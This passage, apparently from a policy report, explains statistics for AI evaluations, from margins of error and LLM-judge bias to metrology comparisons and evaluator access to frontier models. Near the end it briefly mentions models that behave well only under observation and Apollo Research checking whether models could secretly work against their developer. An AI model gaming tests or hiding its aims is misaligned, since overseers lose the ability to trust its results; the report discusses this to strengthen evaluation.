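A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, here about 8 points, will contain the true rate in about 95% of tests. The result is therefore 46% ± 8 points, or 38% to 54%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies this formula by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger set of similar questions, but evaluators rarely draw them that way. Most of the agent tasks came from existing benchmarks, so the 8-point margin covers other tasks in the same style but not the jobs a company might give an agent.

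The formula also fails when *p* is at or near 0 or 1. If an agent attempts no break-ins during 20 ordinary jobs, *p* and the standard error are both 0, which implies that the tester can be certain the agent never breaks in. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead for pass rates on small tests. It puts the upper limit for this agent at about 16%. Arawjo also warns against bootstrapping, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by drawing new random samples from the existing results. In simulations with fewer than 100 items, bootstrapping usually made the results look more certain than they were.

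### Why repeated attempts help only up to a point

If a model tries each task *K* times, the square of the standard error is

(*V*ₜ + *V*ₐ / *K*) / *n*

*V*ₜ measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and *V*ₐ measures the randomness in its answers to the same task. Making more attempts at each task reduces only the error from *V*ₐ. In Miller's example, where every level of difficulty is equally common, *V*ₜ is 1/12 and *V*ₐ is 1/6. With 156 tasks, the standard error is 4 points for one attempt per task, and it would stay above 2.3 points however many attempts were made.

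Ten attempts at each of 156 tasks produce 1,560 answers. A tester who treated these as answers to 1,560 separate tasks would get a standard error of 1.3 points, which is lower than is possible in this example. The correct method is to average the scores for each task, then calculate the standard error from the 156 averages.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model picks the right answer to one true-or-false question 60% of the time and to another 40% of the time. Without randomness, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. Miller gives an example in which this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which is as much as the differences between questions and the randomness in the answers contributed together before.

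Running more attempts also doesn't show how the score would change under other test settings. In the Network's first joint test, changing the prompt moved the reading comprehension score by far more than the margins of error the teams had reported.

### Tasks that belong together

The basic formula assumes that each task provides separate evidence, but many benchmarks include several questions about one text or the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a text will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one text provide less evidence than ten questions about ten texts.

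Clustered standard errors allow for this. If *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i* and *s̄* is the average score, then

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. When a model tends to get such questions right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that for Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It grew by about a tenth on RACE-H, which has a few questions per passage.

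The agent test had 156 tasks in nine languages, or 1,404 runs for each agent. If the runs were independent, the standard error of Model A's overall 46% would be 1.3 points. If a task always had the same result in every language, the translations would add no information and the standard error would be 4 points. The true standard error is between the two.

Evaluations of language models may often understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An evaluator might then report a margin of error of 3 to 5 points when it should be 8.

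### These questions or questions like them

How much uncertainty to report also depends on the claim being made. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

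Benchmark accuracy measures performance only on the questions in the benchmark, so the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. In Miller's example, with 156 tasks and ten attempts at each, the standard error would be about 1 point for benchmark accuracy and 2.5 points for generalized accuracy.

NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An institute could then correctly report that one model did better on a set of science questions, but not that it is better at science. Ministers usually care about the broader ability, so institutes should normally report the wider margin of error for generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the test covers every relevant case, for example if a bank tests its help desk on every type of refund it offers.

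### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions, and the first gets 140 right (70%) and the second 128 (64%). If an evaluator has only these totals, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 200) ≈ 0.047

The lead is 6 points with a margin of about 9, so it could easily be due to chance.

The evaluator can do better by comparing the answers question by question. Suppose both models got the same result on 176 questions. On the other 24, only the first model was right 18 times and only the second was right 6 times. The lead is still 6 points, but now its standard error comes from the differences on individual questions:

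√((24/200 − 0.06²) / 200) ≈ 0.024

The margin falls to just under 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation is more precise because a question's difficulty affects both models and largely cancels out. Korea's institute compared English and Korean this way in the agent test.

The comparison requires results for each question, which companies and institutes often do not publish. Miller asks evaluators to report at least the difference in score between each pair of models, the standard error of that difference, and the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions.

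### How many tasks are enough

Power analysis estimates before a test whether it is large enough to detect a difference that matters. If *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *V* is the variance of the item-by-item differences, the test needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × *V* / *d*²

questions. The first number limits false alarms to 5%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. Miller sets *V* at 1/9 and looks for a difference of 3 points, which requires about 969 questions.

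That calculation assumes no randomness in the answers. If each model answers each question once, and partly at random as in Miller's earlier example, *V* rises to 4/9 and the test needs almost 3,900 questions. With 156 tasks, it could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Under these assumptions, the agent test was large enough to show that Model A did better than Model B, which scored about 23 points lower on average, but too small to establish a 5-point difference between two languages.

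### Sharing information between groups of tasks

Most tests of agents can't include a thousand tasks, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents the tool that UK AISI used to analyse the agent test. The tool fits hierarchical models, which are statistical models that reflect how the data are grouped, with attempts belonging to tasks, tasks to benchmarks, and benchmarks to broader subjects. It estimates all the levels together, so results in one group inform the estimates for the others.

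For example, suppose an agent solves all five tasks about fraud but about 60% of the tasks on other subjects. A report of 100% for fraud would rely too much on five tasks, while a report of 60% would ignore them. If the other results count for as much as ten extra tasks, the estimate is

(0.6 × 10 + 5) / (10 + 5) ≈ 73%

A hierarchical model estimates this weight from the data. It pulls an unusual result strongly towards the average if the subjects generally have similar scores, and only slightly if they differ a lot or if the unusual result comes from many tasks.

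HiBayES uses Bayesian statistics. The evaluator states a range of plausible scores in advance, and the tool updates it with the results to give a probability for each possible score. This is useful for decisions about thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a safety rule that treats a model as dangerous if it scores above 25%. It would be odd to call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. If a model scores 28% on 156 tasks, the probability that its true rate is above 25% is only about 80%, assuming no strong prior expectation. A government could decide beforehand how high this probability must be before it acts.

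In one example in *HiBayES*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall score is about midway between the two subject scores, which is sensible if both subjects matter equally. An evaluator could get a similar figure by averaging the two percentages, so the model's main advantage here is a more realistic margin of error.

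Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. This is risky with little data, because both intervals could be wide enough to hide a large difference. It is safer to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval for the difference between the models falls within that range.

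Luettgau and colleagues think Miller's methods are a good start but need too much data for many agent tests. But Miller's formulas are easier to check and work well for large benchmarks. The case for hierarchical models is stronger when groups are small or unequal. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that the ones that ignore the grouping can produce false differences between models. In an agent test, the hierarchical estimates of how reasoning affected scores were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from bootstrapping whole groups. A stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate, though, since a strong pull towards the average would also make it stable.

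NIST used a related method on the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. It usually gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averages, but required more assumptions. The method can also show what kind of extra testing would make a score more certain. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about data tables and a set about logical fallacies. Answers to the same question varied more on the fallacy test, so it would benefit more from repeated attempts at each question. Success varied more from question to question on the table test, so it would benefit more from additional questions.

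### Why a judge's errors do not average out

None of these methods removes a judge's bias. If a share θ of a model's answers is correct, the judge passes a correct answer with probability *a*, and it fails a wrong one with probability *b*, then the average score it reports is

θ*a* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this formula to show that raw judge scores are generally biased. The counts for the Japanese judge in the Network's multilingual test give an *a* of 1 and a *b* of about 0.47. With this judge, a model with 80% acceptable responses would appear to have 91%, and one with 50% would appear to have 77%. The 30-point gap between them would appear as 14 points, no matter how many responses the judge marked.

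A judge that is equally lenient to all models leaves their order unchanged. But some judges favour longer answers or answers from the same model as the judge, which can change the order. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 when marked against the known answers, but 12.7 points lower on one judge's raw marks, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 17.3 points. The interval was misleading because it accounted for chance but not for the judge's bias.

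*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper by UK AISI researchers, proposes a way to look for such biases. The method predicts each mark from who gave it, which model wrote the answer and, if relevant, the answer's length. This can distinguish a judge that is strict with everyone from one that favours a particular model. The worked examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in real judges.

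Judges can also be inconsistent. A judge may rate answer A above B, B above C, and C above A, so no ranking fits all its choices. *Skewed Score* includes a check for such cycles. Marking each answer several times can average out random inconsistency, but a judge that mistakes a polite warning for a refusal will probably repeat the mistake.

### What agreement with people proves

Evaluators usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, and rely on its marks if agreement is high. Arawjo's simulations suggest this is unsafe. For several common measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no marks, the risk fell as agreement rose but did not disappear.

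This is likely because a precise judge with a small bias gives very consistent marks, so the bias stands out from the noise and looks like a real difference between two models. The size of the risk depends on the biases Arawjo built into the simulations, so it may be lower for a particular real judge.

People may also disagree for good reasons. Two markers might both think a sarcastic comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic. If the form forces them to choose, one may tick "yes" and the other "no", although they have the same opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate such forced choices from careless mistakes and real differences of interpretation. Evaluators who combine all the marks into a single "correct" answer lose these distinctions.

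Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge that ranked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for ambiguity. They recommend letting markers select every reasonable option. A "maybe" option can serve the same purpose if the instructions clearly explain when to use it. In the Network's agent test, a "maybe" could have recorded doubt about what safe behaviour required.

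### Correcting a judge with human marks

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap marks from a judge with a smaller number from people. In its basic form, the estimate is

judge's mean on all items + mean of (human − judge) on a labelled sample

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers and passes 60%. People mark 100 of them, chosen at random, and pass 50%, whereas the judge passed 58% of the same 100. The judge was 8 points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected score is

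0.60 + (0.50 − 0.58) = 0.52, or 52%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this kind of estimate is right on average even with small samples. Its precision depends largely on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagreed on 12 of the 100 answers, the standard error would be a little under 4 points, compared with 5 points for the human marks alone, so adding the judge would improve precision about as much as adding roughly 80 to 100 human marks.

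The correction fails if the sample of responses people check is not random. If they had checked only the responses that the Japanese judge marked as fails, they would have agreed with it every time and never found the bad responses it had passed. People also need to mark enough responses. Arawjo's software gives no result with fewer than 15 human marks, because earlier research found that with very few marks the correction can be worse than using the human marks alone.

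An automated judge adds little if its marks correlate weakly with human marks. Arawjo suggests using one only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, the level at which it helps as much as having about 50% more human marks. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use. Newer versions of the method automatically give a poor judge's marks less weight, so the result stays close to the human average.

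Evaluators may want to save work by measuring a judge's errors once and applying the correction to other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an estimator that is suited to this, which works backwards from the judge's score and its error rates:

θ = (reported score + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Reusing the error rates is valid only if they are the same for every model. In Fiedler's biology example they were not, and the shared correction made the result worse, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33 points instead of 12.7. The judge was so poor at marking Gemma 3's answers that *a* + *b* − 1 was only about 0.09, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error.

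Prediction-powered inference with separate human marks for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, three times the true figure. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with margins of error, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models.

The method saves less human marking when each group of results needs its own sample. In a test like the Network's agent exercise, with two agents and nine languages, 100 human marks for each combination of agent and language would come to 1,800 marks for 2,808 runs. The method is much more useful for a benchmark with thousands of answers per model.

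The correction also relies on the human marks being correct. Guerdan and colleagues warn that forcing people to choose one label for an ambiguous answer can therefore bias the corrected score. If people must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" and tend to pick "unsafe" when both seem reasonable, the corrected score will have the same bias, however many answers they mark.

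## What would make results from different institutes agree

Two institutes can each report their margin of error honestly and still get results that don't match. Physicists and chemists have worked on this problem for more than a century, using methods from metrology, the science of measurement. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, current ways of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. For example, a regulator who can trust a score only to within 15 points has to set a limit 15 points stricter than one who has an exact score.

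### How laboratories agree on a weight

Suppose a shopkeeper weighs a bag of coffee and the scale shows 1,002 grams. The quantity measured is the mass of the bag, and the unit is the gram, which has the same definition everywhere. An inspector then puts a 1,000-gram test weight on the scale, and it again shows 1,002 grams. The scale reads 2 grams too high near that value, so the bag weighs 1,000 grams.

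The inspector has calibrated the scale. In the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), the field's standard dictionary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step relates known values to an instrument's readings, and the second uses that relation to turn later readings into results.

The inspector's weight also needs calibrating against a better one, and so on up to a national standard. In the entry JCGM's *metrological traceability*, a result is traceable if it "can be related to a reference through a documented unbroken chain of calibrations". Every calibration in the chain adds some uncertainty. If the national laboratory's weight contributes 0.01 grams, the inspector's 0.1 grams and the shop scale 1 gram, the combined uncertainty is

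√(0.01² + 0.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.005 grams.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the shop scale, so a better national standard would not help the customer. JCGM also notes that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that nobody made a mistake.

Medical laboratories check blood tests with reference materials, which have to be uniform and stable enough for that use. JCGM's *certified reference material* gives the example of human serum with a certificate that states its cholesterol concentration and the uncertainty of that figure. A laboratory that measures the serum can see how far off its result is. According to JCGM's *reference material*, a material without a stated value can still be used to check precision. A laboratory can measure it many times to see how much the results vary, but it can't tell whether they are all too high.

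Countries also need a reason to trust one another's laboratories. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) established a Mutual Recognition Arrangement for this purpose on 14 October 1999. The first signatories were the national metrology institutes of 38 countries and two international organisations, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from the Japanese research institute AIST. By 2021 the arrangement covered institutes from 63 member states and 39 associates.

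*CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA)*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes the arrangement as the framework through which national metrology institutes demonstrate that their standards and certificates are equivalent. Each institute declares what it can measure and how accurately, and other experts review the claim. The evidence includes comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same thing. Anyone can look up the claims and comparison results in a free database, described in BIPM's *The CIPM MRA database (KCDB)*. In 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 approved capabilities, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016).

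The Network's members have made no similar promise to accept one another's results. If they wanted to make one, they could limit it as the CIPM arrangement does, by recognizing particular measurements rather than everything a laboratory does. An AI institute might then earn recognition for multiple-choice tests in English but not for tests of agents in Telugu.

### When two results count as agreeing

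Calibration laboratories often judge a comparison by the *E*ₙ score. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network of chemistry laboratories, explains how it works. The score divides the gap between a laboratory's result and a reference value by their combined uncertainty:

*E*ₙ = (*x*(lab) − *x*(ref)) / √(*U*(lab)² + *U*(ref)²)

*U* is the expanded uncertainty, usually two standard errors, which gives a confidence level of about 95%. A score between −1 and 1 is acceptable.

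Suppose two institutes test the same model, each on its own random draw of 156 tasks from the same large collection. One reports 46% and the other 57%. The standard error is about 4 points in both cases, so each *U* is about 8 points. With the first result as the reference,

*E*ₙ = (0.57 − 0.46) / √(0.080² + 0.079²) ≈ 0.98.

The results pass, although they are 11 points apart. Chance could explain the whole gap, but a minister might read 46% as "fails more often than not" and 57% as "succeeds more often than not".

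An institute can also pass because its stated uncertainty is large. Two institutes that each ran only 20 tasks could report 35% and 65% and still pass, with a score just below 1. A good *E*ₙ therefore means little unless the uncertainties are small enough for the decision at hand. Conversely, an institute that understates its uncertainty can fail with a good result.

If both institutes use the same 156 tasks, they can run a more sensitive test by comparing results task by task. Suppose the model passed 22 tasks only at the second institute and 5 only at the first. The gap is still 11 points, but its expanded uncertainty falls to about 6.4 points. The gap is now about 1.7 times its uncertainty, so chance probably doesn't explain it, and the institutes should look for a difference in their methods.

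In the Network's first joint test, the American and British scores for reading comprehension clearly failed to agree. They were 9.4 points apart, and if the published margins are standard errors, *E*ₙ is about 9. Neither team had made a mistake, since they had used different prompts on purpose. Calibration would not fix the disagreement because the teams had measured two different quantities under the same name.

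The formula also needs a reference value. Eurachem explains that the organiser of a comparison can set one independently of the participants or derive it from their results. AI institutes mostly have only the second option, because nobody has a more accurate test to check theirs against. If every institute marks the same correct answer as wrong, the reference value will be wrong too.

### Reference models

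AI testing already has rough counterparts to some of these tools.

| In metrology | Closest counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|
| Reference material | A model with fixed weights |
| New batch of reference material | A sealed set of test questions |
| Common procedure | Shared test software |
| Calibration certificate | A standard report |
| Unit and scale | An ability scale from educational testing |

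Institutes can store the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training, and run the same model years later. The Network has used such models in all its joint tests. Suppose the Network's members agreed that one model scores 60% on a specified set of 1,000 questions and settings, with an uncertainty of 1 point. A new institute that got 54% would know that something in its set-up was wrong before it tested anything important.

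No institute appears to have issued an open-weight model with a certified score. A certificate would have to identify the exact model file and the precision at which to run it, and somebody would have to keep the file available. For now, open-weight models resemble reference materials without an assigned value, so institutes can use them to check whether their results agree, but not to determine which result is right.

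Even with a certified score, the new institute could not correct every other model's result by adding 6 points. The error might come from a low limit on answer length, which would lower the score of a model that reasons at length far more than that of one that answers briefly. The inspector's 2-gram correction works for coffee because the scale responds only to mass. Medical laboratories need reference materials to be commutable, which means that different methods respond to them in the same way as to patients' samples. A chatbot from 2024 probably lacks this property as a reference for the newest agents.

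The members would need a weak, a middling and a strong reference model, and they would have to add stronger ones regularly. If they used only one model and it solved none of the hard tasks, they could not tell from its results that some of those tasks were broken.

### Sealed questions, shared software and standard reports

NIST and some benchmark creators already keep test questions secret, but the institutes lack a common store of such questions, with rules on who may use them and when to retire them. Testing a closed model sends the questions to the company that runs it, so even careful use can expose them.

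Chemists also use up their reference materials, and before a batch runs out, they measure the new batch against the old one. Institutes could do the same by running several models on the old and new questions. If the models average 60% on the old set and 52% on the new one, the new set is harder, and the lower score doesn't mean the models have become worse.

Shared software is the most advanced of the counterparts. Inspect and Moonshot are both in regular use and remove many accidental differences in how institutes send questions and extract answers. The institutes still have to agree on which version and settings to use.

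Sharing software also makes agreement less informative. Metrologists distinguish repeatability, which is agreement under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement across different places, operators and equipment. Two institutes that run the same code on the same model have mostly tested repeatability, and a bug in the code will affect both results. Singapore and Korea built their software separately for their test of office agents, and got 57% and 35% for the best agent. With shared software, they might never have learned how much the result depended on the set-up.

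Standard reports are further behind. One of the NIST consortium's task groups is to prepare documentation templates, while the Network's members disagree about how flexible a template should be. The most useful thing to add would be what metrologists call an uncertainty budget, a list of every source of uncertainty with its size. If the choice of tasks contributes 4 points, the prompt 3 and the judge 2, and these errors are independent, the standard uncertainty is

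√(4² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 5.4 points.

If both institutes had this uncertainty budget, the 11-point gap between 46% and 57% would give an *E*ₙ of 0.72, and a gap of 15 points would also pass. A fuller account of uncertainty makes results more likely to agree but less precise, which is probably one reason so few evaluators provide one.

This idea predates governments' AI institutes. In *Metrology for AI* (2019), the Google researchers Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo argued that a benchmark is an instrument and that researchers should report its precision and the smallest change it can detect. They complained that researchers commonly compared two AI systems without saying whether the benchmark could detect the difference between them. Their example was a benchmark for judging how similar two words are.

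### A common scale of ability

If two institutes use different questions, their percentage scores are hard to compare even when everything else is the same. Examination boards face this problem every year, and many use item response theory, the method that Desai and colleagues applied to benchmarks. Its formula calculates the chance that a model answers a question correctly from the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty.

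The formula does not fix the zero of the scale, so each institute will get its own zero. The institutes can connect their scales by including some of the same questions in both tests. Suppose institute A estimates the average difficulty of these shared questions as 0.2 and institute B as 0.9. The questions are identical, so values on B's scale must be 0.7 higher than on A's. A model with an ability of 1.5 on B's scale therefore has an ability of 0.8 on A's, and a 69% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 on A's scale. Without the adjustment, A would expect 82%.

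On such a scale, a model one unit above another has about 2.7 times the odds of answering any given question correctly. This is the closest thing AI testing has to a unit of ability. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing evaluations on a theory of capability, cites a study by Castleman and colleagues that applies the method to mathematics benchmarks. But the institutes have not agreed on a shared set of questions, or on which abilities to measure on such a scale.

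A scale also makes sense only if its tests all measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats convergent and discriminant evidence together as grounds for trusting that several benchmarks estimate one general capability. If one model is better at algebra and another at geometry, a single mathematics score hides the difference.

The method also requires a question to be equally difficult for every model with the same ability. This isn't true if one of the models has memorised the answer, and it may not be true if the question is in Kiswahili and one of them learned mostly from English text. Examination boards can look for such questions in the answers of thousands of students, but AI testers usually have only a few dozen models, many of them closely related and from the same companies.

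Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that what counts as AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales that people choose. A scale built from short exam questions would rank models by a different kind of ability than one built from week-long software projects. Perrier therefore proposes a formal theory of measurement for AI, which would also let researchers connect test results with the risk calculations that engineers use. So far the proposal only outlines a research programme, so institutes could not yet adopt it as a method.

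### What metrology institutes are doing

Some of the organisations that keep national measurement standards have begun to work on AI. NIST is both the American metrology institute and the home of the American AI institute. In France, LNE similarly belongs to the metrology system and takes part in INESIA.

The UK keeps the two apart. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards, is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement. The government announced the centre on 29 January 2026 as part of a fund for AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the government's procurement website, Find a Tender (2026). It includes sharing knowledge with international partners.

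NPL scheduled the official launch of its Centre for AI Measurement for 10 November 2026. *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes planned work on problems the Network also has, including defining what a test measures, quantifying uncertainty and making results more comparable. The programme included talks on protocols for measuring AI, and a deputy director of UK AISI was due to join a panel.

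The laboratory's experience is mostly in other areas. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) reviews its earlier research on AI and emphasizes uncertainty. The laboratory's projects have included software that reads heart recordings and mammograms. A doctor can eventually find out whether that software was right, but no such check exists for a score on how well a chatbot could assist a terrorist.

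In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NPL accepts that metrology institutes' thoroughness can make them slow, that they have far less money and staff than large technology companies, and that most of them lack expertise in the social effects of AI. But it thinks they can contribute methods, standard data sets and independence from the companies. It seems realistic for metrologists to help the AI institutes design comparisons and calculate uncertainty, while the AI institutes decide what is dangerous enough to measure.

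### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

A company may change a model overnight and keep its name, while a kilogram weight stays nearly the same for decades. The analogy can still hold, because blood samples and patients change too, and a doctor treats a cholesterol result as true of one sample on one date. A test result for a model can likewise apply to one version on one date. This works well for open-weight models, but for closed ones the institute has to trust the company to say when something has changed.

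A more serious difference between testing AI and weighing a bag of coffee is that test questions can leak. Publishing a question can make it useless, whereas one weighing does not make the next less accurate. Institutes can replace questions, as examination boards do, but each replacement costs money and makes comparisons over time less certain.

The lack of an agreed unit matters less than it seems, because JCGM accepts a measurement procedure as a reference for traceability. Engineers have long used quantities that depend on a procedure. To find the Rockwell hardness of a metal, a technician presses a standard point into it with a set force and reads the hardness from the depth of the mark. A metal with a hardness of 60 is harder than one with 30, but not twice as hard. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between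 April and July 2026, still counts such ordered properties as measurable.

"The score on these 156 tasks, with this prompt, this limit and this judge" could be a quantity of the same kind. Laboratories could agree on it and get consistent scores without settling what intelligence is. A minister would still have to ask how those scores relate to the world outside the test.

Medicine has gone further and made results comparable even when laboratories use different procedures. Doctors who prescribe the blood thinner warfarin check how long a patient's blood takes to clot after a laboratory adds a reagent, but different reagents give different times. Manufacturers therefore compare each reagent with an international reference preparation and give it a sensitivity index, ISI. The laboratory then calculates

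INR = (patient's clotting time / normal clotting time)^ISI

If a laboratory's reagent has an index of 1, a patient whose blood takes 2.5 times as long as normal to clot has an INR of 2.5. A laboratory whose reagent has an index of 2 would measure a ratio of only about 1.58 for the same patient, but squaring that ratio also gives about 2.5. Both laboratories report the same INR, which has no physical unit.

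Psychologists also compare abilities that have no physical unit, and AI researchers are borrowing their methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the ways psychologists justify conclusions from their tests can guide tests of language models. *Developing the PsyCogMetrics AI Lab to Evaluate Large Language Models* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an online platform that applies such methods to models.

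These examples answer the objection about units, but they depend on the subjects being similar. The INR works well for patients on warfarin and less well for people with liver disease, whose blood clots poorly for other reasons. Two models with the same score may differ more in how they reached it than any two patients do, and the next generation of models may differ again. An AI version of the sensitivity index would have to be checked for each new kind of model.

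A model can also react to being tested. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Many patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, so doctors ask those patients to measure it at home as well. AI testers can similarly compare test results with records of ordinary use, when a company lets them see any. But the problem can be worse for AI, because developers may train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the test.

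A common test could even make this worse. As more institutes use the same tasks, more descriptions of those tasks will end up in training data, and models will recognise them more easily. Ten institutes could then test a model that behaves well only under observation, get nearly identical results with *E*ₙ scores close to zero, and all be wrong. So each institute has good reason to keep some tests of its own, and to investigate any model that does much better on the shared ones.

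## Who gets access to the models and who runs the tests

An institute that has its own tests still needs a model to run them on. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the most capable models are usually closed, so their developers decide who may test them, when, and how much the testers may see.

### What each kind of access reveals

| Kind of access | What a tester can do | What the tester may miss |
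|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does | Abilities that the safeguards hide, and the reasons for an answer |
| Early access | Run the same tests while the developer can still repair the model or delay its release | Changes the developer makes after the test |
| Safeguards removed | Measure what the model can do when it does not refuse | How well the safeguards would stop a real user |
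| Model internals | Examine the model's weights, unedited reasoning, earlier versions or training data | Anything that nobody yet knows how to find there |

These kinds of access can overlap. For example, anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, but usually only after release, when the developer can no longer take them back.

Testers who can only send prompts and read answers have black-box access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* cites research by Casper and colleagues, who consider this insufficient for many rigorous audits. If a model scores 80% on a chemistry test, its answers alone may not show whether it had memorised the questions, but a tester with access to the training data could search it for those questions. Access to a model's unedited reasoning can also matter, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

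In November 2026, OpenAI promised four private evaluators "deep access". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see some of what the company's researchers see, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

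Deep access does not make an evaluator independent. OpenAI signed up these evaluators itself, and although Goodfire will publish its findings, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires that evaluators have enough time and computing power, as well as access, and that they be free to choose their methods and present their results as they see fit.

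### Agreements without legal force

The US institute announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as non-binding memoranda that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. The British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June.

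Both institutes later examined more closely how the companies' systems worked. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that UK AISI described "deep system access" from developers in September 2025. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they were working with both institutes to test and strengthen their safeguards. The American agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added testing in classified settings, though all this work remained voluntary.

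The public learns little about which models the institutes receive. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had received Gemini 3 from Google DeepMind. The government answered that it did not give a running commentary on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But five months later a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

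Voluntary agreements let governments start testing without waiting for a law, and a company may show a trusted partner more than it would show a regulator that can fine it. But an institute has no remedy if the company stops sharing. Events in September 2026 also showed that the company's own government could interfere.

### The British institute's access in autumn 2026

The Trump administration had begun to control access to new models before then. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, it had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

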